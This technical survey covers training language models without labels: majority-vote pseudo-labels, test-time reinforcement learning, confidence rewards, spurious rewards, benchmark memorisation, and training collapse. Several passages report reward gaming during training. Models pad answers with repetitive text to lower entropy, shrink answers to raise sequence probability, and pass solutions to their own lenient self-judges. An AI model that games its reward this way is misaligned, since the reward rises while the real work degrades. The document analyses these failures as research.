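Round trips need a task that a model can usefully reverse. For other tasks, a developer can have the model answer the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. A confidence reward doesn't need several answers, because it scores each output by the model's confidence while writing it.

### Voting without training

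The simplest method needs no labels or training and changes only how a model answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The model writes several chains of reasoning, and a program extracts the final answer from each and picks the most common one. This improved accuracy on every task for all four models in the experiments.

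Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample has a 60% chance of being right. The majority of nine independent samples is right if at least five of them are:

P = Σ C(9, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 9, or about 0.73

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's samples are independent. If each sample is right 40% of the time, a majority vote is right 27% of the time with nine samples and 2% with 101. If each sample is right 60% of the time, the figures are 73% and 98%. Voting therefore helps on questions where the model already favours the right answer and does harm where it favours the wrong one.

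With more than two possible answers, the most common answer can be correct even if the model is right only 40% of the time. If six wrong answers get 10% each, 64 samples give the right answer about 26 votes and each wrong answer about 6. But if one wrong answer gets 45% of the samples, it receives about 29 votes and wins more often than not. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors of this kind, where the model's most probable answer is wrong, from errors caused by drawing too few samples. Drawing more samples reduces only the second kind.

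*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) used majority voting to create training data. The model answered each question several times, and the researchers kept every chain of reasoning that led to the most common answer. They then fine-tuned the model on these chains to make it more likely to reach that answer on the first attempt. The approach still works on more recent models. In *Better, Faster* (2026), training several Qwen2.5 models on majority answers produced an average gain of 6.14%, slightly less than training on the true answers.

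### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the vote as a reward. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the questions of a test without showing it the answers. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The current model writes 64 rollouts for each question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout.
3. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
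4. The program keeps 32 of the rollouts and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO updates the model, and the next step takes new votes from the updated model.

If 20 of the 32 rollouts match the majority answer, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of 0.77 and each of the others −1.29. If all 32 match, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect.

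The table shows accuracy before and after training. The AMC is an American mathematics competition like the AIME, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
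| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains are large in mathematics and small in science. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved about as much as when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the true answers to the same questions. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training, so the training did more than teach the model to reproduce its original votes.

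This is surprising for AIME, where only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial majority votes were correct. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct, because most wrong answers also differed from the wrong pseudo-label. Suppose the right answer is 8 and ten samples give 7, 7, 7, 8, 3, 5, 12, 20, 31 and 40. The vote picks 7, but the last six samples correctly get 0.

That figure is weak evidence that the rewards are useful, because giving every rollout a reward of 0 on a hard question would also be correct nearly every time, and the model would learn nothing. GRPO reinforces the rollouts that receive a reward of 1, and all three of them are wrong in this example.

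### Confidence rewards and soft votes

Majority voting needs answers that a program can match exactly, as *Semantic Voting* (2025) notes. Confidence rewards avoid this by using the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, collect the formulas, including these three:

Self-certainty: r = (1/|y|) Σ KL(U ‖ πₜ)

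Token entropy: r = −(1/|y|) Σ H(πₜ)

Sequence probability: r = Π πₜ(yₜ)

Here πₜ is the model's probability distribution over the token at position t, yₜ is the token it wrote there, and |y| is the length of the output. U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely.

If a vocabulary has four tokens and all are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39 and the self-certainty is 0. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.94 and the self-certainty rises to 0.43. If they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. Neither measure depends on which token the model then writes.

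Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, so it falls with each token. An output of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each scores about 0.00003, and one of 200 tokens scores less than a billionth. Training with sequence probability as the reward therefore favours short outputs. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes most of that bias.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced INTUITOR, a method that trains models with self-certainty as the only reward. It reports that INTUITOR matched GRPO with true answers on mathematics and generalised well to writing code. But a model that is sure of a misconception gets a high reward for repeating it.

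A soft vote extends voting to answers in free text:

r = |C(y)| / G

C(y) is the set of samples with the same meaning as y, and G is the total number of samples. Suppose a model writes eight explanations of why a bridge collapsed. If five give corrosion as the cause in different words, two give overloading and one gives wind, each explanation in those groups gets a reward of 0.625, 0.25 or 0.125 respectively. Another model or a similarity measure has to group the explanations by meaning, and grouping mistakes affect the reward.

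| Reward | What it needs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Final answers that a program can compare | Calculations, multiple choice |
| Soft vote by meaning | A way to tell whether two answers mean the same | Short explanations, factual answers |
| Self-certainty, token entropy | The full distribution at every token | Any text, if confidence tends to go with quality |
| Sequence probability | The probability of each token written | Outputs of similar length |

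A developer can compute self-certainty and entropy for an essay, but predictable prose isn't necessarily good.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Large gains in accuracy don't prove that the votes caused them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with the true answers and then with worse and worse rewards.

| Reward of 1 for | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
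|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Half of all rollouts, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding the majority answer produced a gain of 27.1 points, 5.7 more than assigning rewards by coin toss. A study that reported only the 27.1 points would therefore attribute to voting a gain that random rewards mostly reproduce.

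These rewards seldom worked outside the Qwen family. The two OLMo2 models improved significantly only when the reward used true answers. When Shao and colleagues ran test-time reinforcement learning on ten models, the Qwen models improved substantially, but most of the Llama and OLMo models gained nothing. Zuo and colleagues, however, report a 15-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500. Differences in set-up may explain the conflict, but nobody has shown which ones.

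Shao and colleagues suspected that training brought out a habit Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, and was right in 60.9% of those and 28.0% of the others. After training, it wrote code in about 90% of its answers or more, even with random rewards. But if its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, writing code in 90% of answers would have raised overall accuracy by only 8 points. Writing it in every answer would have added 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards.

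It is also unclear how a random reward can favour any habit, since its effects should average out. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* suggests that the cause may be clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token that starts at 0.50 has a range of 0.40 to 0.60. Under random rewards, clipping tends to push the probability back up if it falls below the range and back down if it rises above it. A token that starts at 0.85 has a range of 0.68 to 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so it never gets the downward push, and training tends to make already likely tokens even more likely.

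### Test questions the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen had probably been trained on much of MATH-500. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. In one example, the related Qwen2.5-7B was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and it completed the problem, which is about powers of 2, and solved it.

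Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems on LiveMathBench, a test from May 2025. It also completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025. The gain from 12.9% to 40.2% in test-time reinforcement learning was on the 2024 problems. When Shao and colleagues used AIME 2025, rewarding true answers had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

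If a model has memorised answers, a random reward could raise its accuracy by making it more likely to recall them. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 samples from the starting model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding every answer except the correct one quickly ruined the model.

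However, the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. They are long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, and the correct reward gives partial credit for close answers. The experiment also didn't include an ordinary majority-vote reward. The experiment supports the view that the effect of random rewards depends on what a model already knows, but it doesn't show that voting fails on new problems.

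Other results suggest that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), flawed rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task, although the model almost never wrote code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts of random tokens. The outcome depended heavily on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, so the prompt can bring out useful behaviour that the reward doesn't identify. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this debate and considers the cause unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

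### Controls for a claimed gain

A developer can test whether the majority vote contributes anything to training without settling that debate. The most informative comparison is a second training run with random rewards and everything else unchanged.

| Control | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Random rewards | A gain that comes from the training procedure |
| Rewards for the answer format alone | A gain from presenting answers properly |
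| True answers, where available | How much of the possible gain the vote misses |
| Test questions newer than the model | Recall of memorised answers |
| A model from another family | A peculiarity of one model's earlier training |
| The starting model with its best prompt | An artificially low starting score |

The last control matters because Qwen's base models are sensitive to their prompts. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, which wraps each question in the markers of a conversation, greatly lowered the models' accuracy. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain on MATH-500 only restored the accuracy it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu recommend comparing a paper's starting scores with official or standardised ones, which are sometimes higher.

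A similar problem may affect test-time reinforcement learning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle one. A lack of mathematical skill would not easily explain the lower score on easier problems. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right. Some of the gain probably came from the model finishing its answers and stopping before the limit.

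Testing on new questions also shows whether the model learned anything beyond the ones it practised on. Zuo and colleagues found that training on one benchmark improved scores on the others, but those were all older tests. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024 without answers and tested it on AIME 2025. The model scored 4.6% after test-time reinforcement learning and 17.1% after a variant that also rewards unusual reasoning among the rollouts that agree with the majority vote.

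### Why wrong votes can still help

Even if a gain passes these controls, it is puzzling that training can improve a model when so many of the votes are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at all the questions in a batch together. Each question contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the model's parameters, and training adds the gradients into one update. Every question uses the same parameters, so an update from one question also changes the answers to the others.

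In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output for two Qwen3 models, and for 0.83% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with batches of 64. The rest came from the other questions in the batch. In batches of 8, a question's own share ranged from 3% to 30%, so the explanation depends on a large batch.

Wilson and colleagues examined 76 questions for which Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong in the first batch. They estimated that the full update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

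This works only if the errors cancel. For B gradients with a typical length s and an average alignment ρ, the length of their sum is given by

‖v₁ + … + v_B‖² = B · s² · (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

Alignment is 0 for gradients in unrelated directions and 1 for gradients in identical directions. The sum of B unrelated gradients grows with the square root of B because they partly cancel. If the gradients share a direction, even slightly, their sum eventually grows in proportion to B.

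For Qwen3-4B-Base, gradients from true labels had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the vote was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The differences between the voted and true gradients had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as gradients from random rewards. Wrong votes might favour 312 on a triangle problem and 3/8 on a probability problem, which are answers with little in common, but correct answers to both problems may involve the same habits, such as checking each step.

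The table compares the combined error with the combined true gradient when 40% of votes are wrong, using values calculated from the formula. The calculation assumes that the individual errors and true gradients have the same length and that the true gradients have an alignment of 0.022.

| Questions in the batch | Relative error, if errors are unrelated | Relative error, if errors also have an alignment of 0.022 |
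|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

A larger batch removes unrelated errors but leaves most of a shared one.

To check this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted true labels. Flipping 30% of the rewards at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged, though the theory predicts an update only 40% as large. They then flipped the rewards for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. With 20% of the rewards flipped this way, the cosine similarity to the true update fell to 0.29. With 31%, it was −0.13, so training would have moved slightly away from the right answers.

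### Measurements on five models

Two batches of different questions produce different updates even with true labels. To measure this difference, Wilson and colleagues first split the questions into halves and compared the true-label updates from each half. They then replaced the labels on one half with votes and repeated the comparison. The last column gives the estimated cosine similarity between the voted and true updates for an unlimited number of questions, with a 95% interval. Estimates can exceed 1 because of sampling error.

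| Model | True against true | Vote against true | Estimated similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

On all five models, updates based on majority votes pointed in the same direction as updates based on true labels, as far as the data can show. The comparison leaves out questions where every sample was right or every sample was wrong, because true labels then give no gradient, though votes still can. Including these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base barely changed the estimated similarity, but it increased the part of the vote-based update perpendicular to the true-label update from 0.43 to 0.75 of the true-label update's length. Questions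 that are too hard for the model therefore add noise that a batch has to average out.

Confidence rewards did worse because they favour the same kind of response on every question. INTUITOR's similarity to the true update was 0.90 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B. Its bias toward certain response lengths explained much of the shortfall on the Qwen models. After correcting for length, its similarity was 0.94 to 0.97 on those models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. Wilson and colleagues also tested a reward for matching one randomly chosen sample, which had a similarity of 0.96. On average, this reward equals an answer's share of the samples, as in soft voting, so soft voting probably has a small bias too.

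### Training on true labels still ends ahead

Training on votes produced a less accurate model than training on true labels, even though the updates at each step were similar. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with true labels, using the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with true labels. The difference was larger for 64-sample votes, whose accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes and to 84.5% after training on true labels.

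Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close this gap. The errors at different steps had a small shared component, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, and accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues do not claim that this explains the whole gap.

Results from other studies vary more. Wilson and colleagues calculated what share of the gain from training on true labels each label-free method achieved. The self-rewarded training in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), which also rewards agreement with the current model's majority vote, achieved from 55% of the gain for Qwen3-14B-Base to 100% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It achieved 92% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but true labels had improved that model by only about 6 points.

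The training comparison by Wilson and colleagues used a single Qwen model, and Wu and colleagues found signs of memorised benchmarks in the Qwen3 series as well. Some of the improvement on MATH-500 could therefore come from recall. The gradient measurements are better evidence because they compare two rewards on the same responses and include two Llama models.

Developers should keep the errors unrelated by taking votes from the current model and using varied, new questions. When Wilson and colleagues used the starting model's votes at step 20, the labels were nearly as accurate, but the update contained only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes. If a model has the same misconception about many questions, its errors will push the update in the same direction, and no batch size will remove them. Repeating a small set of questions also lets errors build up,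 and test-time reinforcement learning went through the 30 AIME problems 80 times. Over longer runs, votes can also collapse onto wrong answers while the reward keeps rising.

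## Why training on majority votes collapses, and when to stop

Each round of voting uses samples from the current model, so an update that makes an answer more common also makes it more likely to win the next vote. Training therefore moves probability towards the outputs that were already most likely, which researchers call sharpening. Sharpening raises accuracy as long as those outputs are mostly right. In a long training run, the reward often keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall, a stage researchers call collapse.

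### How the leading answer takes over

Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy weights each output by exp(r/β), and majority voting makes r either 1 or 0. He and colleagues use this to derive the effect of one update. If p is the total probability of the most common answer, an exact update changes it to

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β) and shrinks every other answer by one common factor.

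Suppose β is 1, a wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the right answer has 35%, and other answers share the remaining 25%. The odds of the wrong answer start at 0.67, and each update multiplies them by 2.72.

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| After one update | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| After two updates | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| After three updates | 93% | 4% | 3% |

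A five-point lead for the wrong answer is enough to nearly eliminate the right one. If the right answer had started at 40%, the same updates would have raised it to 93%.

He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 if the most common answer stays the same in every vote and every update moves its probability at least some fixed fraction of the way from p to p′. If each update goes the whole way, the combined probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update. Real training takes one gradient step per vote, so it moves more slowly. Outputs that reach the majority answer keep their relative odds, so the probability of a lucky guess grows by the same factor as that of a careful solution.

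The proof also measures the penalty for each update from the current policy, so the reference model moves during training. If the reference were fixed at the starting model, the odds could grow by at most a factor of e^(1/β) in total, and the wrong answer in the example would stop at 64%. When β is small, this limit is too high to be useful. He and colleagues added a penalty with a β of 0.005, and it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They suggest that the reward and the penalty conflict and make training erratic. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too weak, since the formula would let the odds grow by a factor of e^200.

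To test the assumptions, they trained on four problems from MATH-500, one at a time, with 1,024 samples in each vote. The most common answer never changed. For one problem, its probability rose from 13% to 39% in ten steps and to 99.8% in fifty. But votes this large have little sampling noise, and the main experiments used only eight samples. In the example above, the right answer beats the wrong one in 36% of eight-sample votes and ties with it in another 16%. The first assumption can therefore fail when two answers are almost equally likely.

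### Training on 17,000 problems

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base without a KL penalty on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early on, training on majority votes matched or beat training on true labels on all three tests. After that, the model's answers matched its own majority votes more and more often while its accuracy fell.

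The researchers then varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the KL penalty and the number of updates per batch of samples. Votes of 32 rollouts led to collapse within 180 steps and votes of 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. A larger vote is more reliable, but it also pushes the model harder towards the majority answer. Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because most of the rewards came from votes by an outdated model. Combining the most stable settings delayed collapse to about step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the data.

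He and colleagues conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit, not an engineering problem. Their evidence is good for one small model, but the timing of collapse varies too much between models for one model's step count to apply to another. Under the same reward, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been trained further after its base stage, still received correct rewards more than 80% of the time at the end of its run.

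Confidence rewards fail in more visible ways. The model trained on sequence probability drifted to very short answers. The two rewards that average over tokens, entropy and log-probability, led to repetition. Suppose a 100-token answer has an average entropy of 0.50. If the model adds 400 tokens of repeated text with an entropy of 0.05 each, the average drops to 0.14 and the reward improves, although the answer is the same. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded more slowly, and their failures are harder to notice because a wrong solution from a collapsing model can still look normal.

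To see what happens to individual answers, the researchers also trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, rewarding average log-probability instead of votes. They recorded the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. Two answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became more confident in its initial answer.

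### Small datasets

Collapse also depends on the number of problems. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Sets of 32 and 128 stayed stable, while sets of 512 or more collapsed. The outcomes for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three random seeds. After 600 steps, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The researchers suggest that the model memorises answers to a few problems without changing how it solves others.

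They then chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, every vote on these problems was wrong. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

A small set therefore protects the model's general ability but not its answers to the problems in the set. This matters for test-time reinforcement learning, where the training questions are the ones the developer wants answered. A developer who trained on those 32 questions would get 32 confident wrong answers. The improvement on other tests also needs to be compared with a control run that uses random rewards.

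A related experiment has a similar weakness. He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where the most highly rewarded sample was usually wrong. The model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right, but the same had happened when it trained on those two directly. They were probably the most likely of the 25 to improve.

### How questions pull on one another

Sharpening alone doesn't explain why accuracy collapses. If each question had its own parameters and settled on its first majority answer, the trained model would be as accurate as its first votes, which are usually better than single samples. But in the runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, nearly all the rewards were wrong by step 200, which can happen only if the model votes wrongly on nearly every question. Training had not yet finished its first pass through the data, so the model had never trained on the questions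 it was now voting on. Updates from other questions must have made its votes on these worse.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism. In a simplified model, every question has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds of + on question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only that question, v affects all of them, and λ sets how strongly. In a language model, v might stand for a liking for short answers or for a particular number. When three samples vote, the average push towards + on a question where + has probability p is

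F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

If one question has p at 0.60 and another at 0.40, the pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, and their effects on v cancel. If chance then tilts both slightly towards +, to 0.62 and 0.42, the pushes become 0.057 and −0.039, and the net push increases the tilt. At 0.90 and 0.10 the pushes also cancel, but after a tilt to 0.91 and 0.11 they become 0.067 and −0.076, which reduces the tilt. A small tilt grows when the probability of the preferred answer is below about 0.79 and shrinks when it is above.

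Training therefore involves a race. Each question becomes more confident through its own parameter, which changes only when that question comes up. The shared parameter changes with every update. With more questions, each one stays undecided for longer and the tilt has more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, collapse sets in when

λ² · N · ln(F*/F₀) ≈ 2.6

where N is the number of questions, F₀ is the push at the start and F* is the largest possible push, 0.096. The form of the expression comes from the theory, and the value 2.6 from fitting the simulations. With λ at 0.1 and an initial preference of 62%, the formula gives just over 500 questions, close to the 536 that Ding measured. Starting at 54% lowered the critical number to 189, and starting at 75% raised it to 8,740. Models that started above 79% never collapsed. In runs that did collapse, the model gave the same answer to every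 question, and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of guessing.

Ding also tested the mechanism on a small neural network that judges whether three digits add up to more than three others. One version runs the network on the original input and on the input with its halves swapped, then subtracts one result from the other, so any push toward the same answer on every input cancels out. This version never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added a shared bias back. This is good evidence that the shared bias causes collapse, at least in this network.

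The theory was much worse at predicting individual outcomes. Forecasts based on measurements of the untrained network correctly predicted whether collapse was more likely than not in 71% of conditions, no more often than always forecasting collapse would have. One network that the theory rated as safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Prediction is difficult partly because the strength of the coupling changes during training. Ding did not test any pretrained language model, so the explanation of why He and colleagues saw a threshold between 128 and 512 problems is still a hypothesis.

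### Cancellation and accumulation

This is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that the errors in votes on different questions are almost unrelated and largely cancel within a batch. The pushes in Ding's model also cancel at first, but never perfectly, and the remainder can grow from one update to the next. At the critical number of questions, it grows about 14-fold (e^2.6) before the answers become too confident to amplify it. By then the errors are related because they favour the same answer.

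The experiments also differ in length, since Wilson and colleagues compared individual updates and trained for only 20 steps, while collapse took hundreds of steps in most of the Qwen runs. They found a small shared component in the errors at different steps, which is what a slowly growing tilt would produce. If this reconciliation is right, the alignment between vote errors should rise before accuracy falls. Repeating their gradient measurements throughout a run that collapses would test this.

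Large batches cancel much of the error within a single update but protect only weakly against a tilt that builds up over many steps. In Ding's simulations, raising the batch size from 8 to 128 questions increased the critical number of questions only from 355 to 765.

### Questions that settle early

A model can settle on a wrong answer to a single question long before the whole model collapses. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this using MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. They used majority votes to train three language models on one question at a time until one option reached a probability of 95%. They also trained the models on some sets of questions together, continuing for 300 steps. In those sets, an option reached 95% on 1,792 questions, and no other option later overtook it.

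When two options are close at the start, chance in the first few votes can decide between them. If each option had its own parameter, the runner-up would win with probability

P = 1 − Φ(g / (s√η))

Here g is the logarithm of the ratio between the two starting probabilities, η is the step size, s measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For options at 40% and 35%, g is 0.13. If s√η is 0.25, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. Dividing the step size by four halves s√η and lowers this to 14%.

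In a real model the options share parameters, so lowering the probability of option C may also lower B's probability more than A's. This side effect consistently favours one of the leaders, and smaller steps do not remove it. Slower training therefore makes the result more predictable, but the option that wins may be the one that started in second place. When Hwang and colleagues ignored the side effect, they had to assume step sizes 12 to 40 times the real ones to fit the results.

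They also measured the side effects before training and simulated each race to forecast its outcome. These forecasts beat a statistical model fitted to the outcomes using the language model's initial uncertainty and the gap between the leading options. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of a probability forecast, were 0.057 to 0.084 lower. A developer could use such forecasts to find where a label would be most useful. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the leading option was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions.

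The same study provides evidence of coupling in pretrained language models. When Hwang and colleagues trained a model on 64 questions together, the initial leader won on 68% of them, compared with the 83% they expected from separate training. The frequencies of the answer letters shifted almost exactly as the simulations had predicted, which suggests that training on some questions moved the answers to others towards particular letters. However, 64 questions are too few to show collapse. The experiments also covered only single-token answers and excluded questions on which the model was already confident.

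### Remedies for wrong majorities

A remedy for sampling error may do nothing for a wrong preference. For questions with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* writes the probability of a wrong label as

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

B is 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. V is the probability that a vote picks an answer other than the most probable one. More samples reduce V, which helps only when B is 0. In the example where the wrong answer has a probability of 40% and the right one 35%, the right answer is ahead in 36% of votes with eight samples, about 30% with 64 and about 3% with 1,024.

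**Abstaining** means skipping questions without a clear majority. A 50% threshold would exclude the example, but it would keep a question on which the model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time. Ding's theory gives another reason to abstain, which is that undecided questions are the ones that amplify a shared tilt. Ding suggests training on confident questions first but has not tested this. The developer should apply the threshold to votes from the starting model, because sharpening raises agreement on other questions too, and questions that fell below the threshold at first may later pass it without any new evidence.

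**A two-stage vote** accepts a label only if a second, fresh group of samples picks the same answer. This also filters out chance results but keeps mistakes the model makes consistently. In the example, with eight samples per stage and ignoring the other answers, a single vote picks the wrong answer about 56% of the time. When two votes agree, they are wrong about 63% of the time.

**Cautious updates** keep the doubtful questions in training but reduce their effect on the model. The method in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* pairs a response that gives the majority answer with one that doesn't, and trains the model to prefer the first. On close votes, it gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks this way. Suppose the model ranks one pair this way with a probability of 0.8 and another with 0.4. The size of each pair's update is proportional to 1 minus this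 probability, so equal weights give an average of 0.40. Weighting each pair by the fourth power of its probability gives the first pair 94% of the weight and reduces the average to 0.22. The method also uses a cache that limits forgetting.

Across six benchmarks and five models, the method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 cases. That count includes ties, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy improved. According to the paper, the method can't identify a wrong answer that the model consistently prefers.

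**Rephrasing the question** tests whether an answer depends on the wording. Co-Reward, a method described by He and colleagues, gives a response one point for matching the majority on the original question and another for matching the majority on a rephrased version. If "at least three" misleads the model but "three or more" does not, the majority answers to the two versions will differ. But if the model has learned a wrong formula, it will usually make the same mistake on both versions.

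**Checking with a tool** can overturn a majority, because the check's result doesn't depend on how often the model gives an answer. To check a proposed integral, a program can compare numerical values at several points. Suppose 20 samples give the wrong answer eight times and the right one seven times. If a program confirms six of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, the right answer wins six to one when only confirmed answers are counted. But the program has to test the original question. If the model writes the program, the same misreading of the question can affect both the answer and the check.

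An experiment by He and colleagues shows that an easy check is useful even without a tool. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and anyone can check a solution with simple arithmetic. The researchers rewarded the model according to its own judgements of its solutions. For both base models, this led to higher accuracy than rewarding confidence. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to over 80%, while the base version learned with only one of two checking prompts. In the base-model runs, the judgements also became less accurate around step 200, as the policy found solutions that the model wrongly accepted and a calculator would have rejected. The accuracy of the judgements then recovered to just over 50%.

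**Balancing the answers** acts on the coupling between questions. Ding rewarded variety in the answers across a batch, which stopped the small network from giving one answer to everything. The network's accuracy still fell to chance, because it learned an arbitrary rule that produced both answers equally often. This reward is also unsuitable when the true answers are unbalanced.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence from outside the model | Effect on a stable wrong majority |
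|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | Which questions count | None | Removes it only if the vote is close |
| Two-stage vote | Which labels count | None | Usually confirms it |
| Cautious updates | How much a close vote teaches | None | Slows learning if the vote is close |
| Rephrasing | The wording behind the votes | None, if the model does the rephrasing | Exposes errors that depend on wording |
| Tool check | How the label is chosen | The result of the check | Can correct it |
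| Balanced answers | The mix of answers across questions | An assumption about that mix | None on a single question |
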